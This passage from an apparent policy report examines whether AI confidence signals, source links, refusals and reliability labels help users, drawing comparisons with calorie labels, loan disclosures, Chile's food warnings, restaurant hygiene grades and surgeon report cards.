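Most of these experiments introduced people to an unfamiliar signal and tested them within minutes. With practice, people can learn to use even a badly calibrated one. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's answer about which colour of dot was most common, along with its confidence, in each of 50 rounds. Participants guessed whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their guess was correct. The colours were equally common, so the confidence figure was the only clue.

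When the AI was overconfident, people correctly judged whether it was right in 55% of the first ten rounds and 87% of the last ten. This was about the same as the 86% reached by the group whose AI was not systematically over- or underconfident. People had learned that a middling confidence figure from the overconfident AI meant it was probably wrong. The only signal many people failed to learn was a reversed one, in which high confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong. That group's average still rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of the group never really learned the rule.

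This is encouraging for underconfident signals, which rank answers well but give the wrong percentages. But chatbot users seldom find out whether an answer was right. A firm could supply some of that feedback, for example by showing users a few practice questions with known answers. Chatbot users' signals are also far weaker than the one in this experiment, where someone who used the AI's confidence perfectly would have been correct 97% of the time.

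Evidence from ordinary use is thin and points to a small effect. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. After an answer that contained hedging, users were about 10% more likely to ask for evidence or confirmation, relative to carrying on, and about 4% more likely to dispute the answer. The pattern was more useful in technical help, where users asked for support more often and disputed answers less. But chatbots may hedge more on questions where users would have checked the answer anyway, so the hedging may not have caused the checking. The records also contain only what users typed, so they miss any checking done outside the chat.

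Yazan and colleagues gave 199 participants six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and recorded the web pages they visited. Some participants always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. A friendlier chatbot made people agree more with its wrong answers, which suggests that tone can counteract any confidence signal shown with the answer.

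The chatbots in that study gave no confidence signals, so participants' habits may have stayed fixed partly because they had nothing to react to. Participants also earned £0.10 for each question whether or not they got it right. Even so, the finding suggests that confidence signals could save time for people who check everything, by letting them skip checking the answers marked as confident. People who never check will probably ignore a small "58%" too, and would need a more noticeable signal.

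### Links and refusals instead

Unlike a confidence signal, links can expose an error even when the AI's confidence is high. *PaperTrail* cites a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. By the test at the start of this section, no confidence signal based on a real model's own uncertainty has done as well.

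Links don't help users when they are missing, false or too much trouble to check. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the AI answers they analysed appealed to an authority such as research or experts, though their automated count is probably too high. Only 1.33% contained a web address, but the records may have lost some links that users saw. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) points out that AI search tools often produce references that are inaccurate or don't support the text. People interviewed by Warren and colleagues had come across links to websites that didn't exist, and one admitted to skipping sources when in a rush. The interviewees preferred a quotation from the source beside the claim to a link alone. Even users in a rush could read a quotation in a few seconds, but the firm would have to make sure it was real.

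In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted a second AI system tended to be more accurate, but people who used ordinary web search did not. Those who chose to consult a second AI may differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence for telling everyone to do it.

Withholding a doubtful answer is a stronger step than attaching a confidence signal to it, because the user never sees the answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested how 599 Americans react to this. Each participant rated 18 responses, and the AI refused none, two or four of the questions. People were most satisfied with right answers, then with wrong answers, and least with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. An unexplained refusal scored about 1.2 out of 5. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised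 that to 1.9 when the AI refused two questions but made no significant difference when it refused four.

Nobody told the participants which answers were false, and none of them acted on a false answer. Someone who had taken the wrong dose on a chatbot's advice might rate a refusal more highly. The preference still realistically reflects how users would rate a chatbot in ordinary use, when most errors go unnoticed.

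Nahar and colleagues also found that refusing some questions did not make a chatbot's remaining answers seem more trustworthy. Participants were right not to trust those answers more, because the researchers had made half of them wrong in every group. A chatbot that refused mainly when it was about to make a mistake would deserve more trust in its other answers, but whether people would notice remains untested. People with a strong dislike of uncertainty rated the refusing systems lower, although abstention would protect them most because they were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

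### What doubt costs in right answers

With each of these designs, users lose some right answers, and how many they lose depends on what they do with doubtful ones. In the earlier checking example, a signal marked 20 of every 100 answers as 58% likely to be right, so 11.6 of those 20 would be right and 8.4 wrong. In the puzzle experiment, a hedge based on the AI's own uncertainty reduced acceptance more when the move was right (by about 37 percentage points) than when it was wrong (by about 16), though these figures are rough because the sample was small.

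| What happens to the 20 doubtful answers | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Users react as they did in the puzzle | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| The chatbot declines all 20 | 11.6 | 8.4 |
| Users check all 20 and catch every error | 0 | 8.4 |

If users simply trust marked answers less, they reject about three right answers for each mistake they avoid. At those rates, they would avoid more wrong answers than they reject right ones only if less than 30% of the marked answers were right. Few signals could achieve that on a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. The trade can still be worthwhile for a drug dose, where one mistake may matter more than three unnecessary doubts, but not for a recipe.

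Declining all 20 avoids all 8.4 errors but loses the 11.6 right answers. It makes most sense where users can't check and a mistake is dangerous. Checking all 20 loses no right answers but takes 40 minutes at two minutes each, so users need the time and a source to check against.

The most promising design therefore leaves most answers unmarked, flags the few that are likely to be wrong, and tells the user which claim to check against a quoted source. It would most help people who are willing to check some answers but don't know which. It would do little for people who never check answers or who have no time to, such as a nurse on a night shift. Nobody has yet tested the whole combination on ordinary chatbot users.

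## Do labels change what people choose, and when is there too much information?

A reliability label matters when people choose an AI system or decide not to use one, before they see any answers. Hardly anyone has tested such labels on AI users. Governments have required labels on food and loans for much longer, and researchers have measured what people chose afterward.

### Choosing among AI systems

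In Erlei and colleagues' simulated market, 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, and a right answer earned them 10p either way. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

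Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others could see an accuracy score for each system, but a third of the bad systems scored high too, just as a real product can do well on a test and badly in use. A last group of 30 could also see a rating of the data behind each system, which exposed the remaining bad ones. The researchers tested this full disclosure only in the market with nine bad systems.

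The table gives the chance, calculated from the design, that a delegated decision would be right if the participant picked at random among the systems that looked best.

| Bad systems out of ten | Names only | Accuracy shown | Accuracy and data quality shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 68% | 81% | Not tested |
| Six | 45% | 65% | Not tested |
| Nine | 23% | 34% | 90% |

Participants who saw the accuracy scores got about 1.2 more decisions right out of every ten when three systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six were. When nine were bad, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

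People used the scores to choose a system but hardly used them to decide whether to delegate at all. In the market with six bad systems, someone of average skill could expect 55% accuracy when deciding alone, 45% when delegating with only the systems' names to go on, and 65% when delegating with the scores. That person should therefore never have delegated without the scores and always have delegated with them. Yet participants in that market delegated about half their decisions, with no significant difference between the two groups. A published error rate might similarly move people from a bad chatbot to a better one without discouraging them from asking questions that no chatbot answers well.

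With full disclosure, participants could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, and they almost always picked a good one when they delegated. But they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, and lost about five right answers out of 30 by deciding the rest themselves.

Other results from the same market suggest that this was not information overload. Participants with full disclosure saw only two facts about each system, and they got about 2.8 more decisions right out of ten than those who saw only accuracy, so the second fact helped them a great deal. They also delegated far more than the other groups in that market, who delegated about a third of their decisions when they should have delegated none.

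Erlei and colleagues suggest that people overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. The effort of searching may also have contributed. Participants had to hover over a system to see its ratings, and the pool changed after every decision, so finding the one good system took five or six looks on average. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no fully informed group in a market where good systems were common.

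The researchers recommend "strategically minimal disclosures" over exhaustive ones. They point out that people who saw only accuracy scores in the market with three bad systems did about as well as fully informed people in the market with nine. But this compares two different markets. In the only market where the researchers tested both kinds of disclosure, people did much better with the fuller one.

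### Calories, credit cards and payday loans

The best summary of the evidence on calorie labels is a Cochrane systematic review, *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025), which combined 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants. People who saw the labels chose 11 fewer calories for a 600-calorie meal, a reduction of 1.8%, and the reviewers are confident of that figure. People may also have eaten 35 fewer calories, but the reviewers have little confidence in that estimate, which comes mostly from short laboratory studies.

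The reduction is small for any one person. A diner whose order was average in calories would move to about the 48th percentile. But the reviewers think it could matter for public health when millions of people see the labels. Their main search for studies ended in August 2021, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2025) notes that the review omits a number of recent studies.

Accuracy labels might affect choices more than calorie labels do, because a diner may still want a burger after reading that it has 900 calories, but nobody wants a wrong answer about paracetamol. On the other hand, an accuracy label gives only an average for the whole system, while a calorie count describes the dish the diner is about to order.

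A 2009 US law on credit cards allows a direct comparison between disclosure and limits on what firms may do, because it introduced both. Monthly statements had to show how long it would take to clear the debt with only minimum payments, and what monthly payment would clear it in 36 months. The law also restricted late fees and over-limit fees. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues studied 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks, comparing consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law did not cover.

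The share of accounts paying roughly the 36-month amount rose by 0.4 percentage points, from 5.3%. The researchers found no evidence of a change in total payments, and estimate that the disclosure saved cardholders at most $57 million a year in interest. The fee limits, which also helped customers who never opened a statement, saved cardholders $11.9 billion a year, more than 200 times as much. The researchers found no sign that banks raised interest rates to compensate. Many customers who banked online could see the repayment disclosure only by opening a PDF of the full statement, so a more visible version might have had a larger effect.

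The disclosure may even have led some people to repay more slowly. On a debt of $1,000 at the average interest rate, the suggested 36-month payment was less than $40 a month. The median account was already on pace to be paid off in 15 months, which would take about $73 a month on the same debt. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't tell whether the people who switched to the suggested payment would otherwise have paid less or more. An AI product that told users to check any answer marked below 70% could have the same problem if careful users then stopped checking answers marked 75%.

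A bank in Mexico mailed messages to some of its riskier customers to test whether a more prominent disclosure would work. Seira, Elizondo and Laguna-Müggenburg (2017), in *Are Information Disclosures Effective*, randomly assigned 167,190 cardholders to receive one of seven messages or none. The customers paid an average of 44% interest a year, and only 3% of those surveyed claimed to know their exact rate. One message showed the customer's own rate in about 50-point type, but it had no detectable effect on debt, late payment or account closures.

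A second message gave the number of months it would take to clear the debt with minimum payments. Customers had guessed 13 months on average, but the real average was 27. Their debts didn't fall. Late payment rose slightly among those who had large debts or regularly paid interest, perhaps because some felt they would never clear the debt and gave up.

The messages about risk did more. Some customers saw a thermometer showing that they were more likely to default than similar people, and their late payments fell by about 8% in the first month. The bank also insisted on a congratulatory version for lower-risk customers, which raised late payments by about 7% and lost the bank money. A reassuring mark on an AI answer could do similar harm. The chatbot user in the study by Warren and colleagues, for example, took "high confidence" to mean there was no need to check.

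The most successful loan disclosure came from payday lenders, which advance cash until the borrower's next payday. Bertrand and Morse (2009), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, worked with 77 American shops and 1,441 borrowers. The shops handed over the cash in envelopes printed with one of three messages, or in the usual plain company envelope:

- the annual interest rate, 443%, beside the rates for a credit card (16%), a car loan and a subprime mortgage
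- the cost in dollars of owing $300 for three months, $270 from a payday lender and $15 on a credit card
- a chart of how many times people typically renew a payday loan before repaying it

Borrowers who saw the dollar costs were 5.9 percentage points less likely to take a loan in each later pay period, a fall of 11% from the usual 54%. They borrowed an average of $55 less per period, while those who saw the interest rate borrowed $38 less and those who saw the chart borrowed $28 less. The dollar message was the only one with a reliable effect in every version of the analysis, which makes it the most promising of the three, but the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish the three messages from one another.

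A survey of some of the borrowers suggests why disclosing the annual rate might work worse. Many gave the rate as about 15%, apparently confusing it with the fee of $15 to $17 for every $100 borrowed. They knew what one loan cost but hadn't added up the cost of renewing it. Confidence signals have the same weakness, since a user who accepts 95% confidence in one answer may never work out that it means about five wrong answers in every hundred.

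Only about a fifth of the borrowers the shops asked agreed to take part, and the researchers could see loans from only one company. Texas provided a larger test in January 2012, when it began requiring all payday lenders to give customers a similar disclosure. Wang and Burke (2021), in *The Effects of Disclosure and Enforcement on Payday Lending in Texas*, found that loan volume fell by 13% in the first six months. That is close to the experimental result, and such a match is unusual and encouraging. But direct limits again had a larger effect. Volume fell by 61% in Austin and 44% in Dallas when those cities restricted the loans themselves.

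None of these studies shows that borrowing less left people better off. A payday loan that pays for repairs to the car someone drives to work may be worth its price. For the same reason, a drop in AI use would be poor evidence that a reliability label had worked, unless the people who stopped using AI had been getting wrong answers.

### What the successful labels had in common

| Disclosure | When people saw it | What they could compare | Alternative | Effect |
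|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of AI systems | While choosing | Ten systems | One click away | 0.8 to 1.2 more right decisions in ten, unless nearly all systems were bad |
| Calories | Mostly while ordering | Other dishes | Usually on the same menu | 1.8% fewer calories chosen |
| Dollar cost of payday loans | After one loan, before the next | A credit card | Borrowing less, or not at all | 11% less likely to borrow |
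| US repayment amounts | With the bill | Two repayment plans | Paying more, if they had the money | 0.4 points more accounts near the 36-month amount |
| Mexican interest rate | In the post | Nothing | Another card, for those who had one | None overall |

The labels that changed choices reached people when they were choosing or shortly before, let them compare options, and concerned something they could easily do differently. The last may matter most. In the Mexican trial, the interest rate message did reduce debt, by about 3%, among customers who already had a card from another bank. That was one of several subgroups the researchers examined, so the result could be due to chance, but it makes sense that people respond to a price when they have an alternative.

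One of the Mexican researchers ran a follow-up at two other banks, with about 30,000 customers in each group. Some customers received a table comparing the interest rates and fees on 14 cards, either once or every month for seven months. Their debts and late payments didn't change measurably, even when they received the table every month. Seira and colleagues suspect that disclosure needs to be combined with easier procedures for switching banks. Changing cards means applying to a new bank, which may refuse.

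Changing chatbots is much easier. Someone who learns that a rival does better on medical questions can open it in another tab and ask the same question for free. Some chatbots also let users choose between a faster model and a more careful one. Showing an error rate beside each name in that menu would meet all three conditions. The same figure on a separate web page would meet none of them for most users, like the PDF that American cardholders had to open. An AI reliability label is therefore more likely to change choices than a credit label, if it appears where people choose.

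A confidence signal has to come with an easy way to check the answer. A user who sees "58% likely to be correct" with no source and no suggestion of whom to ask is like the Mexican customers who learned how long they would be in debt but could do little about it.

### When extra information makes choices worse

Information overload begins when extra information makes people decide worse or stop reading. To demonstrate it, researchers have to give two groups the same information, give one group more on top of that, and find that the group with more does worse. Very few of the studies described so far have found this.

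In the AI market, the extra fact improved decisions. Bertrand and Morse gave some borrowers a savings planner along with the printed message, and found that the planner didn't help by itself or make the message more effective. Some of the Mexican customers with above-average debt also received advice, such as paying twice the minimum, but they did not follow it, and it did not make the message more effective. Spearing and colleagues found that a correction worked better when people had also read a passage about AI's weaknesses. Most additions seem to do little, though a good one can help.

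In the clearest exception, Hershfield and Roese found evidence that people pay less when a credit card statement shows both the minimum payment and the monthly amount that would clear the balance in three years. Two figures are hardly enough to overload anyone. More likely, readers treat the second figure as a recommendation. Shortening the rest of the statement wouldn't fix that, so a regulator who blamed overload might remove the wrong information.

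Overload is more plausible with long documents, such as the stack of 50 forms at a mortgage closing. An AI answer with four or five disclosures falls between that stack and two facts about a system, and there is little direct evidence for that range. Erlei and colleagues warn that too many quality ratings could overwhelm ordinary users, but they didn't test this. They also note that their tasks were manageable, and that people under time pressure might have less attention for the ratings.

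The evidence is mixed on whether extra information hurts people with less education most. Bertrand and Morse found that borrowers without a college degree responded more strongly to short messages, presumably because they had more to learn from a plain dollar figure. In the AI market, people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly earned more, which points the other way. The calorie studies can't settle the question because 18 of the 25 in the review studied better-off people and only one was limited to poorer people.

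The loan studies suggest a different distinction, between people who can act on the information and people who can't. Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a commentary on the payday experiment, points out that borrowers whose loans were large relative to their income did not change their behaviour, perhaps because they were trapped in debt. In Mexico, the months-to-pay message harmed heavily indebted borrowers. An AI user could be in a similar position with a sick child at night, no open pharmacy and no other source of advice. A low score on the only answer available may frighten that person without making the next step clearer.

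### Four disclosures on one answer

Suppose the chatbot's "4 grams" appears with a general notice below it, a score of 95% beside it, three links to sources and amber shading on the dose. Each of these might be defensible alone, but together they can contradict one another. A firm might compute the score from repeated answers and the shading from word probabilities, so the same dose could be scored as reliable and shaded as doubtful. Both could be accurate by their own method, and the user can't tell which to follow.

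Disclosures also compete for attention. In the earlier example, a good confidence score saved a careful user about 38 seconds per answer by making some checks unnecessary. Suppose that user now gets four disclosures, all accurate and clear, but reads only two, chosen at random, and checks the answer whenever the confidence score isn't one of them. The user then sees the score half the time, so the average saving falls to 19 seconds. If each of the two disclosures takes five seconds to read, the saving falls to nine seconds.

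Real users look at what is large, coloured or close to the answer rather than choosing at random, so a firm can keep the useful items from being missed by placing them well. But in an experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw a diagram full of confidence figures clicked on fewer of the links to sources, a hint that the figures crowded out the links. Only the links could have shown them the right answer.

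The general notice is the first thing to remove, because a user who sees a score already knows that the answer might be wrong. A firm could then remove the score from most answers and mark only doubtful claims, with a quoted source beside each, as suggested earlier. It could still let users tap to see the exact percentage, though it should expect few to do so.

A large chatbot company could test which combination of disclosures works best. Four disclosures that can each be on or off make 16 versions of the screen, and the company could try each version on a different group of users at the same time. It should judge the versions by how well users tell right answers from wrong ones, not by which screen they say they like.

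A mandate could lead firms to remove useful information. Under a law like New York's, the notice would be compulsory and everything else optional, so a firm that wanted to reduce clutter could cut only the optional items, which are more useful than the notice. Legislators could avoid this by letting firms drop the notice from any answer that carries a tested confidence signal.

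## Do firms change their products when they must disclose?

No government has yet made chatbot firms publish their error rates, so evidence on how firms respond must come from other markets. Economists use the term "reformulation" for changes a firm makes to a product because of what it must disclose about it. The best evidence comes from food, because researchers can compare a product's contents before and after a law takes effect.

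### Salt, trans fat and breakfast cereal

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2018) pooled 60 studies from 11 countries and estimated separately how labels changed what people ate and what manufacturers put in the food. Labels reduced people's calorie intake by 6.6%, well above the 1.8% reduction in calories chosen that the stricter Cochrane review found. Manufacturers cut sodium by 8.9% and artificial trans fat by 64.3%.

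Labels did not significantly change how much sodium people ate, according to a summary by World Obesity, a federation of health organisations. For sodium, then, firms seem to have responded to labels even though customers didn't. But most of the studies looked at specific meals or products, so the intake figures probably leave out much of the benefit of new recipes. The estimates for manufacturers also come from only a few studies, which the researchers found in a 2014 search.

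A much larger test began in June 2016, when Chile started requiring a warning on the front of packaged foods that exceeded set limits for sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. The first limits for solid food were 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 calories per 100 grams. *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023) studied 94 breakfast cereals, using the purchases of 524,000 regular Walmart customers.

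Shoppers and firms both responded. Sales of cereals with a warning fell by 26% relative to cereals without one. Sales of the labelled cereals fell by less than 26%, because shoppers who switched also raised sales of the unlabelled ones. Of 27 cereals above the sugar limit, nine dropped below it, and six of those ended up between 20 and 22.5 grams. Of 55 above the calorie limit, 13 dropped below it, and eight of those ended up at about 350.

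The researchers kept each cereal's share of sales at its level before the law and recalculated the average contents, so any change had to come from the recipes, not from shoppers switching cereals. Average sugar fell by 11.5% and average calories by 2.8%.

Shoppers' contribution was harder to measure because the cereals' recipes and prices were changing too. The researchers built a model of the market from the sales data and a survey of how healthy people believed each cereal to be. They first ran the model with firms' behavior held fixed, then let firms respond one step at a time. The gains in the table are the benefits of better health and lower spending, minus any loss of taste, for a shopper who spends about $25 a year on cereal.

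| What the model allows to change | Average gain per shopper per year |
|---|---|
| Shoppers' choices | $0.27 |
| Shoppers' choices and prices | $0.25 |
| Shoppers' choices, prices and recipes | $0.46 |

By this estimate, the law was 70% more valuable to shoppers than it would have been if firms had not responded to the warnings. The estimate assumes that the new recipes tasted the same as the old ones. Product managers at the two largest cereal companies told the researchers that they aimed for this and checked it with blind tests.

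The model also explains why so many cereals stopped just under a limit. A cereal with 24 grams of sugar loses its warning at 22 grams and gains nothing more by going down to 15. The cost of changing the recipe rises with the square of the distance from the cheapest version, so if 24 grams is the cheapest, removing 10 grams costs 25 times as much as removing two. Getting just under the limit still raised the cost of making the reformulated cereals by about 4% of the average price.

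This clustering makes it harder for shoppers to tell products apart. A cereal with 22 grams of sugar and no warning looks the same on the shelf as one with 5 grams, and the researchers' interviews suggest that Chileans didn't realise firms were doing this. In the model, so many fairly sugary cereals avoided the warning that shoppers ended up slightly worse off on sugar, and the health gain came from calories.

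A regulator can counter this by setting a stricter limit. If firms could not change their recipes, a sugar limit of 16.5 grams would have helped shoppers most. Since firms can change them, Barahona and colleagues put the best limit at 8.5 grams, which would benefit shoppers 20% more than a limit of 16.5 grams.

Cereal is a middling case. Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, looked at sugar in 13 kinds of food and found that nearly all the yogurts above the limit dropped below it, compared with only about 5% of the cookies. Yogurt makers can replace sugar with a cheap sweetener, but sugar also gives cookies bulk, and they may crumble without it. Firms were also more likely to change a product when it was already close to the limit and when a warning would reduce its sales more. Chile later tightened the limits, and by 2021 sugar levels had fallen again in many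 yogurts and drinks, while most other solid foods had changed much less. Some soft drinks kept their sugar throughout, probably because their makers already sold a sugar-free version.

### The dispute over Los Angeles

Supporters of disclosure have long treated Los Angeles County's restaurant grades as the clearest success of disclosure, and even Ben-Shahar and Schneider accepted that the grades seemed to work. In November 1997, a television report used hidden cameras to show dirty kitchens, and two months later inspectors began issuing letter-grade cards for restaurant windows.

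In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie compared restaurants before and after hygiene grade cards were introduced. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Revenue had been unrelated to hygiene scores, but after the change, restaurants with an A took in about 5% more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. The fall in admissions is the crucial result because higher scores alone might only mean that inspectors marked more generously once a bad grade could cost a restaurant money. More generous marking wouldn't have kept diners out of hospital.

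Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the hospital result while designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness are so few and vary so much that even a 20% fall would have been hard to detect in their trial, and they wanted to know why a fall had been detectable in Los Angeles. They extended the original hospital records from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009 and added reports of confirmed illnesses, which are far more numerous.

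The longer record shows that southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history just before the original data begin. Investigators traced it mainly to eggs from one large ranch. Illness had already been falling for several years when restaurant grading began in 1998, and it was also falling in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
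|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles begins grading) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They applied the original statistical model to the other southern counties as if those had introduced grades in 1998, although none had changed its policy. The estimated effect of these nonexistent grades was a 24% to 27% reduction in admissions, the same as the estimate for the real grades in Los Angeles from the same data.

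They also found a fault in the model. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-borne illness with other digestive disorders, and had assumed that outside Los Angeles the two kinds of illness followed the same trend. But admissions there were falling for food-borne illness and rising for the other disorders, so the assumption hid part of the fall elsewhere and made the fall in Los Angeles look more unusual than it was. With the other southern counties as the comparison, correcting this changed the estimate from a reduction of about 24% to an increase of 2%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

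In a comparison with the whole of California, the corrected model still showed a fall of 14% to 18% for the original list of diseases. The fall became too small to distinguish from chance when Ho and colleagues added campylobacter, a very common food-borne infection missing from the original list.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in their reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, defend the comparison with the rest of the state. They report that illness in Los Angeles fell markedly relative to central and northern California, but not significantly relative to the rest of southern California. They suggest that the grades may have made restaurants in neighbouring counties cleaner too.

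*Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) explains why that is hard to believe. Inspectors visited each of the county's roughly 20,000 restaurants only once or twice a year, so most had no grade card in the first months. If the benefit had spread from Los Angeles, it should have appeared first and most strongly there. Instead, the model shows the same effect across southern California in the first quarter of 1998. Northern California is also a poor comparison, because it had no outbreak to recover from.

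So there is no good evidence that the grades prevented illness, though the corrected estimates are too imprecise to rule out a 10% reduction. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, which still stand. But without the hospital result, the higher scores could reflect cleaner kitchens, more lenient inspectors or both. The Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure laws, reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003, and mentions some evidence of growing leniency. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which covers more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious problems with grading in practice, including the inflated grades in San Diego.

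Some evidence from San Francisco suggests that firms make real changes in response to disclosure. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with Yelp, the review website, which began showing an alert on the pages of restaurants with poor hygiene scores. Customers' interest in those restaurants fell by 9%, and restaurants with an alert became less likely to receive a second one. However, this evidence also relies on inspectors' scores.

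Even the original Los Angeles study gave only weak evidence that disclosure needs to be compulsory. Some cities in the county at first let restaurants decide whether to display their card, and hygiene scores there rose almost as much as where display was mandatory. Jin and Leslie warned that those restaurants may have expected the rule to become compulsory soon. Another possible explanation is that a standard card from a trusted inspector causes most of the improvement, whether or not the law requires restaurants to display it.

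### Surgeons who avoid sick patients

Death rates are more objective than inspectors' grades, but they can mislead too. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery. Suppose, with invented figures, that a surgeon operates on 80 ordinary patients, of whom 1% die, and 20 very sick ones, of whom 10% die. The overall death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon stops accepting very sick patients, the rate falls to 1%, even though the operations are no safer.

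Both states adjusted their figures for how ill the patients were. But by examining patients in person, surgeons can still identify those whose risk is higher than the adjustment accounts for.

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used national records of elderly patients to test whether report cards led surgeons to avoid sick patients. They compared bypass patients with all heart attack patients, before and after the cards were introduced, in New York and Pennsylvania and elsewhere. If surgeons were avoiding sick patients, bypass patients should have become healthier relative to heart attack patients in general, and in the two states with report cards they did. The cards also helped match the sickest patients with the hospitals best able to treat them. But costs rose and health outcomes got worse, mainly for sicker patients, and the researchers concluded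 that the cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

The harm came from surgeons responding quickly to a measure that looked reasonable. This would count as a success if the test were only whether firms respond to disclosure. Erlei and colleagues cite the same research as a warning that suppliers can game a quality measure. They also note that most of the encouraging evidence on disclosure comes from goods that are much simpler to regulate than AI.

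### Refrigerators at the cut-off

Energy Star, the American government's efficiency label, produced the same clustering as Chile's warnings. Manufacturers may put the label on a refrigerator if it uses a set percentage less electricity than the law allows. Sébastien Houde found in *Bunching with the Stars* that manufacturers tended to design models that just qualified, and charged more for them. Energy Star is voluntary, so a cut-off that buyers care about can produce clustering without a mandate.

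Clustering at the pass mark is still an improvement for products that would otherwise have failed. It becomes a problem when the pass mark doesn't change. Even the European appliance labels, whose several grades gave manufacturers a reason to keep improving, eventually needed new grades at the top. AI systems improve much faster than refrigerators, so a pass mark that was hard for most firms to meet one year might be easy for all of them the next.

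### How AI accuracy compares

Evidence from these markets suggests that disclosure improves a product when outsiders can measure the disclosed quality, the firm can improve it cheaply, buyers can see which products are better, and the firm can't raise its score by choosing easier cases.

| Disclosed quality | Can outsiders measure it? | Is there a cheap fix? | Can buyers compare? | Can firms choose easier cases? |
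|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar in yogurt | Yes | Yes, sweeteners | Yes, on the shelf | No |
| Sugar in cookies | Yes | No | Hardly, as most carry a warning | No |
| Restaurant hygiene | Partly, as inspectors differ | Probably, for many faults | Yes, in the window | No |
| Deaths in heart surgery | Yes, but they depend on the patients | No | Yes, in published tables | Yes |
| Refrigerators' electricity use | Yes | For models near the cut-off | Yes, on the product | No |
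| Chatbot accuracy | For questions with agreed answers | For some errors | Only if firms use the same test | Yes |

Disclosure is likely to put more pressure on firms to get facts right than to give good advice. A chatbot's accuracy on questions with one agreed answer, such as the maximum dose of paracetamol, is nearly as easy to measure as the sugar in a yogurt. Accuracy is much harder to measure when users ask for advice about a rash or a contract, because experts may disagree about whether an answer is wrong. A grader paid by the firm could also become lenient in judging those answers, as restaurant inspectors can.

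Some errors are easier to fix than others, just as sugar is easier to reduce in yogurt than in cookies. If a model's own probabilities show that an answer is a guess, the firm can have the model abstain, or look the answer up and quote a source. But when a model confidently repeats a false claim from its training text, the firm has no signal to act on, and correcting the error may require better data or a new model. Users will also notice if a chatbot starts saying "I don't know", whereas the cereal companies worked hard to keep customers from noticing the new recipe. The people in Nahar and colleagues' experiment disliked refusals even more than wrong answers.

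How firms respond also depends on cost. Reformulating a cereal raised the cost of making it by about 4% of its price, whereas estimating an AI's confidence from repeated answers can take ten times as much computing. A firm under pressure would probably start with cheaper methods, or use repeated answers only for questions about health and money. It might also leave its popular model unchanged and point to a more careful one on the same menu, as some soft-drink makers did with their drinks.

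A general notice doesn't help users tell a more accurate chatbot from a less accurate one, because it stays on the screen however accurate the chatbot becomes. In Chile, food firms had a reason to change a recipe because the warning would disappear and set their product apart from its rivals. New York's bill would have put the whole chatbot market in much the same position as chocolate in Chile, where nearly every product carries a warning and shoppers already know why. Barahona and colleagues cite research that found no effect of the warnings on demand for chocolates or cookies.

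A reliability label would let people compare chatbots if every firm used the same test. Its effect would depend on whether the results surprised people. When Chile required warning labels on cereals, those that shoppers had wrongly thought low in calories lost about 40% of their sales relative to cereals without a warning, and the loss lasted. Cereals that shoppers already knew to be high in calories had a small dip in sales that faded within six months. A reliability label would therefore put the most pressure on firms whose chatbots people overrate, and those firms would have the most reason to lobby against it. Barahona and colleagues suspect that similar lobbying happened in Chile. In their model, some cereal makers lost more than 20% of their profits and others gained about 10%.

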